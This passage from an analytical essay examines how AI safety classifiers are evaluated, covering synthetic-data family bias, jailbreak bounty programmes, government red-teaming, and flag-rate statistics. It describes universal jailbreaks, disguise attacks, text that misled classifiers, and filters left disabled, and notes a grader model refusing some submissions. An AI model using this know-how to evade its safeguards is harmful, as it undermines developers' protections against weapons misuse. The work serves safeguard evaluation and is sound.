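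The classifiers with only their last layers retrained did as well on the harder test as some fully retrained classifiers, but they had a much higher loss on validation data, which developers use to check a model during training. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger model underneath helped the partly retrained classifiers handle unfamiliar prompts, an advantage that didn't show up on familiar data. A developer who chose classifiers by validation loss would have rejected good ones.

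The 2,500 human attacks in the harder test were all prompts whose answers Anthropic's output classifier had flagged as harmful. If that classifier missed some kind of harmful answer, the test would lack the prompts that produced it. The classifiers under test were trained on an early version of the same synthetic data, so they could have the same weakness without it lowering their scores.

### Public prompts and new ones

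Public benchmarks include prompts from outside writers, but developers may have trained on those prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten released classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

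These figures combine results on harmful and harmless prompts, in different proportions. The paper's category counts imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new prompts were. A classifier that lets nearly everything through would therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both.

The overall accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts allow the two to be separated. The last two columns of the table are ranges because they depend on how many of the ten new harmless prompts each classifier got right.

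| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

For Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, the drop is real and large. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about one harmful prompt in five in both sets, so nearly all of its apparent 26-point loss comes from the change in proportions, as does most of ShieldGemma's.

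Young suggests that some classifiers may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also a different kind of test, because Young wrote them to disguise harmful aims as business, research or security work. People who labelled them agreed closely (kappa 0.89). Still, one of the examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), which many policies would allow. If a classifier's own policy differs from the test's, $d$ is large and a low score is weaker evidence about the classifier.

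### When a relative writes the test

Waibl and colleagues compared 33 screening systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised classifiers, and others were general-purpose language models that the team asked to judge whether a text was harmful. The team wrote 300 harmful prompts by hand, took 420 from existing datasets and generated 380 with a model. Two of the authors approved every prompt, and they left out borderline cases.

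The generator was an uncensored version of a Mistral model. In the first run, a small Mistral model called ministral-3b scored well above the other systems, catching about 97% of the harmful prompts. The team suspected that it was recognising the writing style of a related model, so they had another model paraphrase the 380 generated prompts. The score for ministral-3b fell to about 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

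Only the 380 generated prompts had changed, so the three-point fall across all 1,100 prompts means that the model missed about 33 more of the generated ones. Its detection rate on them fell by nearly nine points. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a family relationship can inflate a safety score. But it comes from one model in one early run, and Waibl and colleagues didn't check separately whether the paraphrasing had removed a fingerprint. The released version shows no special advantage for Mistral models, since the generated prompts were slightly easier for 20 of 24 systems, by a median of 2.8 points.

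Another model family may have influenced the same test. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the best candidates from the generated prompts before people checked them, and the two Claude models in the comparison later showed the largest advantage on the selected prompts.

| System | Caught, hand-written and existing prompts | Caught, generated prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.8% | 77.4% | +19.6 |
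| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 81.9% | +12.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 70.6% | 80.6% | +9.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.7% | 73.6% | +4.9 |

Haiku may have favoured prompts whose harm it could easily see. The evidence is only suggestive, because a system that misses many prompts has more room to improve on an easier set, and OpenAI's service gained nearly 10 points although it had no part in the selection. But Llama Guard 4 also missed many prompts and gained only 4.9 points. Having a different model choose from the same pool would help test for this bias.

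The benchmark also helps interpret Young's result. All 24 systems caught more of the prompts from existing datasets than of the team's own hand-written ones, by a median of about 11 points. Part of this difference arises because the team wrote no prompts by hand about harm to children, one of the easiest categories to detect. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 97.9% of the existing prompts and 91.0% of the hand-written ones, a much smaller drop than in Young's test. The hand-written prompts were new but direct, so disguise probably explains more of the drop in Young's test than novelty does. The comparison is rough because Waibl and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as harmful, and Young may have treated them differently.

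Automated attacks can change a classifier's measured failure rate as much as human ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found failure rates of 0.03 and 0.19 for the same guard classifier on test inputs from two different attack methods.

### An experiment that would isolate the family effect

Each of these studies either changes several factors at once or keeps the important ones fixed. To find out whether a shared model family does any harm, a developer would have to independently vary the source of the training data, the model trained as the classifier, and the source of the test.

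Suppose company A makes the guarded model and company B makes a model of similar ability. A's generator, B's generator and a group of people each write a training set from the same constitution, with the same number of texts. The developer fine-tunes each company's model separately on each set, producing six classifiers, and tests them on new texts from the same three sources. People label all the test texts. The developer sets the thresholds so that all six classifiers have the same false-positive rate on harmless human messages. The miss rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

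| Who wrote the training data | Starting model | Missed, A's test | Missed, B's test | Missed, human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| A | B | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| B | A | 6% | 2% | 9% |
| B | B | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| People | A | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| People | B | 9% | 8% | 8% |

A developer at company A who tested only on A's text would prefer the classifier trained on A's data, which misses 2%, to the one trained on B's data, which misses 6%. On human text, the classifier trained on A's data does worse, missing 14% compared with 9% for the other.

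Only part of that five-point difference comes from the family relationship, because A's generator may write worse training data in general. With B's starting model, A's data is worse by only one point. The average of the two differences, three points, is the general weakness of A's data. The other two of the five points are lost because A's generator and starting model are related.

Comparing matched and mixed pairs gives the same figure. Classifiers whose generator and starting model come from the same company miss 14% and 10% of the human test, an average of 12%. Those whose generator and starting model come from different companies miss 11% and 9%, an average of 10%. Each generator and each starting model appears once in each average, so differences in their general quality cancel out.

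Measuring a two-point effect to within one point would take up to about 4,000 distinct harmful requests written by people. Fewer would be enough if the classifiers tended to miss the same requests, because the developer compares the classifiers on identical texts. Disguised versions of a few requests wouldn't be a substitute, for the same reason as with the ten questions. The developer should also train each classifier several times, since chance differences in training can shift a score. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over three orderings of the data for this reason.

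Several studies have run parts of this experiment.

| Study | Who wrote the training data | Starting model | Who or what supplied the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, starting-model experiment | Fixed | Three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Fixed |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed: Claude 3.5 models | Claude 3 Sonnet models of several sizes | Transformed questions and human attacks, combined |
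| Young | Not controlled | Ten released classifiers | Public datasets or the author |
| Waibl and colleagues | Not controlled | 24 released systems | The authors, existing datasets or a Mistral model |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Fixed | Fixed | Two automated attack methods |

*ToxiLab* changed the generator's training and added text from a second company's model, but kept the same kind of small classifier. None of these studies varies both the generator and the starting model, so none can separate a family effect from the quality of one company's data or model.

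The human-written parts of the experiment are the main obstacle for a subject like chemical weapons, where real harmful requests are scarce. A developer could run the experiment on a safer policy, such as the ban on deceptive advertising, where people can write both the harmful and the harmless examples at little risk. A family effect there would show that the mechanism exists, but the effect could be quite different in size for chemical weapons, because a generator may be much less capable in chemistry than in advertising.

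## What human red teaming and live traffic add

Developers can collect human-written harmful requests by paying people to attack the system. Attackers phrase requests in their own way. Each blocked attempt also gives them a clue about what to change, so they move towards whatever the classifier handles badly, including weaknesses that nobody put in a test set. Cunningham and colleagues advise developers to keep running such tests, because relying on synthetic benchmarks alone can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases.

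The developer and its models still shape much of human red teaming. In Anthropic's programmes, the company chose the questions that attackers had to get answered, and a rubric grader like the one in its automated tests scored the results. If a constitution omits a dangerous subject, a team that picks questions with the same threats in mind will probably omit it too, and attackers will earn nothing for finding the gap.

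### The first programme

Sharma and colleagues ran their first programme through HackerOne, a company that organises payments to people who report security flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. The team worried most about these because someone without training would need help at many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and each successful report could earn up to \$15,000. The team's best estimate of the participants' effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It based this on usage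 logs calibrated against participants' own reports of their hours, which they may have overstated.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Nine reports had answers to more than six questions at that level. When the team required the full detail of an unrestricted answer, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

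One report seemed to succeed completely, but the cause was a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Scoring the classifier on stored texts could not have revealed this error.

The grading was easier to exploit than the classifiers. Many of the best reports scored well because the checklist gave credit for general background, but Sharma and colleagues considered their answers much less useful than the scores implied. The programme therefore probably overstated how much dangerous help the attackers got.

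The prototype's refusal rate of about 44% on Claude.ai traffic limits what its success can show, because a classifier that blocked every message would also have had a perfect record. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is also compatible with a true rate as high as one in about 1,600 hours. If attackers found them at that rate throughout, the expected number would be about three, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

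### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get past eight questions, arranged as levels. Anthropic's page on the demonstration lists 13,960 users, over 800,000 chats and more than 10,000 hours. Its main figures cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

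Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days and shared \$55,000. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the method needed parts of the answer and had to be changed from question to question. The other two got through every question, but not with one general method.

One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is well below the first programme's upper limit of one per 1,600 hours, so the two results don't conflict. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the company's bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, but that jailbreak came from the demonstration, not the first programme.

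Anthropic concluded that the classifiers can help reduce the risk, especially alongside other safeguards. It also argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain on new attacks. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has more than a week and no reason to report a success, so the developer might not know there was anything to fix.

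The grader was Claude, which compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for the fourth question, so the model family's own refusals on a subject interfered with the test of its safeguards. The effect was small. Anthropic found that only 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader, and most users tried again.

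### Four systems compared

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues ran similar programmes on four systems, with eight questions each. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack drew out answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Because some systems faced far more attempts than others, they compared the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

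The fifth column of the table adds a 95% interval for each rate, on the assumption that findings arrive at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process). For the final system, with one finding, the lower end is the expected count $\mu$ at which one or more findings would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the count at which one or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$1 - e^{-\mu} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu \approx 0.025, \qquad e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu \approx 5.57$$

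Dividing both by 198 thousand queries gives a range from about 0.0001 to 0.028.

| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand queries | 95% interval | Findings that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | None in the bounty |
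| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | None |

All four intervals overlap, and the last system's interval contains the measured rates of all the other systems. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, the last would still have had at most one of their 14 combined findings about 15% of the time. Anthropic says in its summary that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

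The evidence is stronger when the three later systems are combined. Together they had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break than the old one, but there is too little data to rank them against each other. If the true rates for the cascade and the final system were those in the table, a developer would need nearly eight million queries on each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

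The programmes also differed in ways that the intervals don't reflect. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to \$35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their checklists. These changes helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than their rates suggest. But the team also removed the credit limit on queries, and people who can query freely may make more attempts per success, which lowers the rate. The count also includes only users whom the classifiers refused on more than 5% of queries, so the classifier being tested affects the denominator of its own rate.

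Time to discovery gives a rough check, though the samples are all small. The four attacks that got the oldest system to answer every question took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' estimates, and the only one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single finding on the final system took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

A successful attack can still make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that disguised the exchange. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. They still considered such attacks a concern, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

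### Testers outside the bounty

No participant in the bounty for the two-stage cascade found an attack that got full answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of bounty, with about a third as many queries, so outside experts might find universal jailbreaks for that system too.

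Government testers have had more access than bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave them early versions of its classifiers, models without safeguards, internal documents and, in some cases, the classifiers' scores. They found several universal jailbreaks, some of them after deployment, and one led the company to redesign the system's architecture instead of only fixing that one vulnerability.

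The AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that some models now take much longer to break, and Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it called the best defended systems.

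A later independent test, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), had a more favourable result. In July, the researchers tested four companies' models for FAR.AI, a research organisation, using 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques and 500 combinations that experts had assembled. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields.

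| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The differences between companies are far too large to be due to chance, but the zeros are less conclusive. If the random combinations were a fair sample, zero successes in 1,000 tries means that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations work. But the techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, so 300,000 of them could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out any method that adjusts to the target's responses, which makes their test closer to a held-out set than to an attack by a determined person. Their test also covers each company's whole system, so it can't isolate the contribution of a classifier or its training data.

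It is easier to measure whether a patch works than how robust a classifier is in general. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one technique, which the company already knew about.

### Were these gaps in the generated data?

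The attackers' findings fall into a few broad kinds, and not all of them come from the training data.

The output classifier missed answers that looked harmful only next to the question, mainly because it was designed to receive the answer without the question. The exchange classifier learned from the same kind of synthetic data but had a lower rate of findings. The improvement, if it is real, came from giving the classifier both the question and the answer.

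Unfamiliar disguises are more likely to be a coverage gap. Anthropic's pipeline already generates many disguised texts, but public participants and government testers both got through with disguises of the same general types. The generator had evidently not covered all the forms these disguises can take, as we would expect from the earlier arithmetic on rare kinds of text. A successful human attack directly provides an example of a form the generator missed.

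Government testers also got past early classifiers by including text that misled the classifier itself. This may have worked because the classifier learned a shortcut from its data, or because any classifier made from a language model has this weakness, since such models are trained to follow text. The published account doesn't establish which explanation is right.

Software errors can matter more than any gap in the training data, and accuracy measurements miss them when they keep traffic from reaching the classifier. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a setting that disabled both blocking and logging on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time.

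None of these findings is a missing subject, such as the fake reviews in the earlier example. The programmes could hardly have found one, because participants could vary their wording and tactics but the company had fixed the questions. To look for missing subjects, a developer could ask outside experts to write their own harmful questions from a general description of the danger, without seeing the constitution, and then test the classifier on those questions undisguised. The share it missed would be a direct estimate of its gaps in subject matter.

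### What a flag rate measures

Live traffic might reveal the gaps, because real users choose their own subjects. But the figures developers publish about it are mostly flag rates, which largely measure how often a classifier interferes with ordinary use.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals under the 2025 chemical-weapons system amounts to about 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The final 2026 system's rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. Anthropic summarizes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 as an 87% drop.

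The two figures in that comparison come from different traffic and different constitutions, and one is an increase in refused conversations while the other is a share of flagged queries. Cunningham and colleagues give a closer comparison of the four later systems in production.

| System | Production queries refused |
|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
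| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 0.050% |

On these figures, the drop from the older design to the final system is about a third, and the two systems in between refused less than the final one.

None of these rates says much about misses. If $\pi$ is the share of traffic that is harmful, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the flag rate is

$$F = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

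If a classifier goes from catching every harmful exchange to catching none, and its false positives stay the same, its flag rate $F$ falls by only $\pi$, the share of exchanges that are harmful. Suppose 10 of a million exchanges are harmful, and two classifiers each wrongly flag 490 harmless ones. One catches nine of the harmful exchanges and the other catches one. They flag 499 and 491 exchanges, so both have a flag rate of about 0.05%, although the first misses 10% of the harmful exchanges and the second misses 90%. Ordinary daily variation of about 22 flags either way would hide the difference of eight.

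Reviewers could detect the difference by reading the traffic that the classifier passed, but this would be slow. The weaker classifier leaves nine harmful exchanges among almost a million, so reviewers would have to read about 283,000 exchanges for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The contractor episode gives a rough idea of how rare such traffic can be. According to Constantin, Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the affected period, about 133 million exchanges, for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. If those 62 were the only harmful cases, the rate was about one per two million exchanges. Contractors aren't typical users, though, and some of the 62 may be harmless. Because the reviewer was also a Claude model, the count would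 miss harm that Claude models fail to recognise.

A developer can estimate how many harmful exchanges a classifier misses by running a second detector on the same traffic. If the classifier catches $a$ harmful exchanges, the second detector catches $b$, and $c$ appear on both lists, the total number is about $ab/c$, provided that the two detectors' misses are independent. Suppose there are 100 harmful exchanges and each detector catches 50. If the misses are independent, about 25 exchanges appear on both lists, and the formula correctly gives 100. But if the detectors share blind spots and 40 appear on both lists, the formula gives 62.5, and the classifier appears to miss 20% of harmful exchanges when it misses 50%. A second detector from the same model family could share the classifier's blind spots and make it look better than it is.

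Other evidence about what classifiers miss comes from investigating people rather than counting flags. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic paid for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, notes that the report includes several incidents in which people used the company's models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A handful of such cases among millions of exchanges would not noticeably change a flag rate of 0.05%, whether or not the classifier caught them.

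Even a reviewer with plenty of time may be unable to label some live traffic from the text alone. In cybersecurity, breaking into a system can be a crime or a paid security test, depending on who is doing it and under what authorisation, according to Anthropic's framework for Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The company expected to block many such requests until it had better ways to give access only to legitimate users. A generator can write the authorisation into a training example and label the text accordingly, but in live traffic anyone can claim to be authorised.
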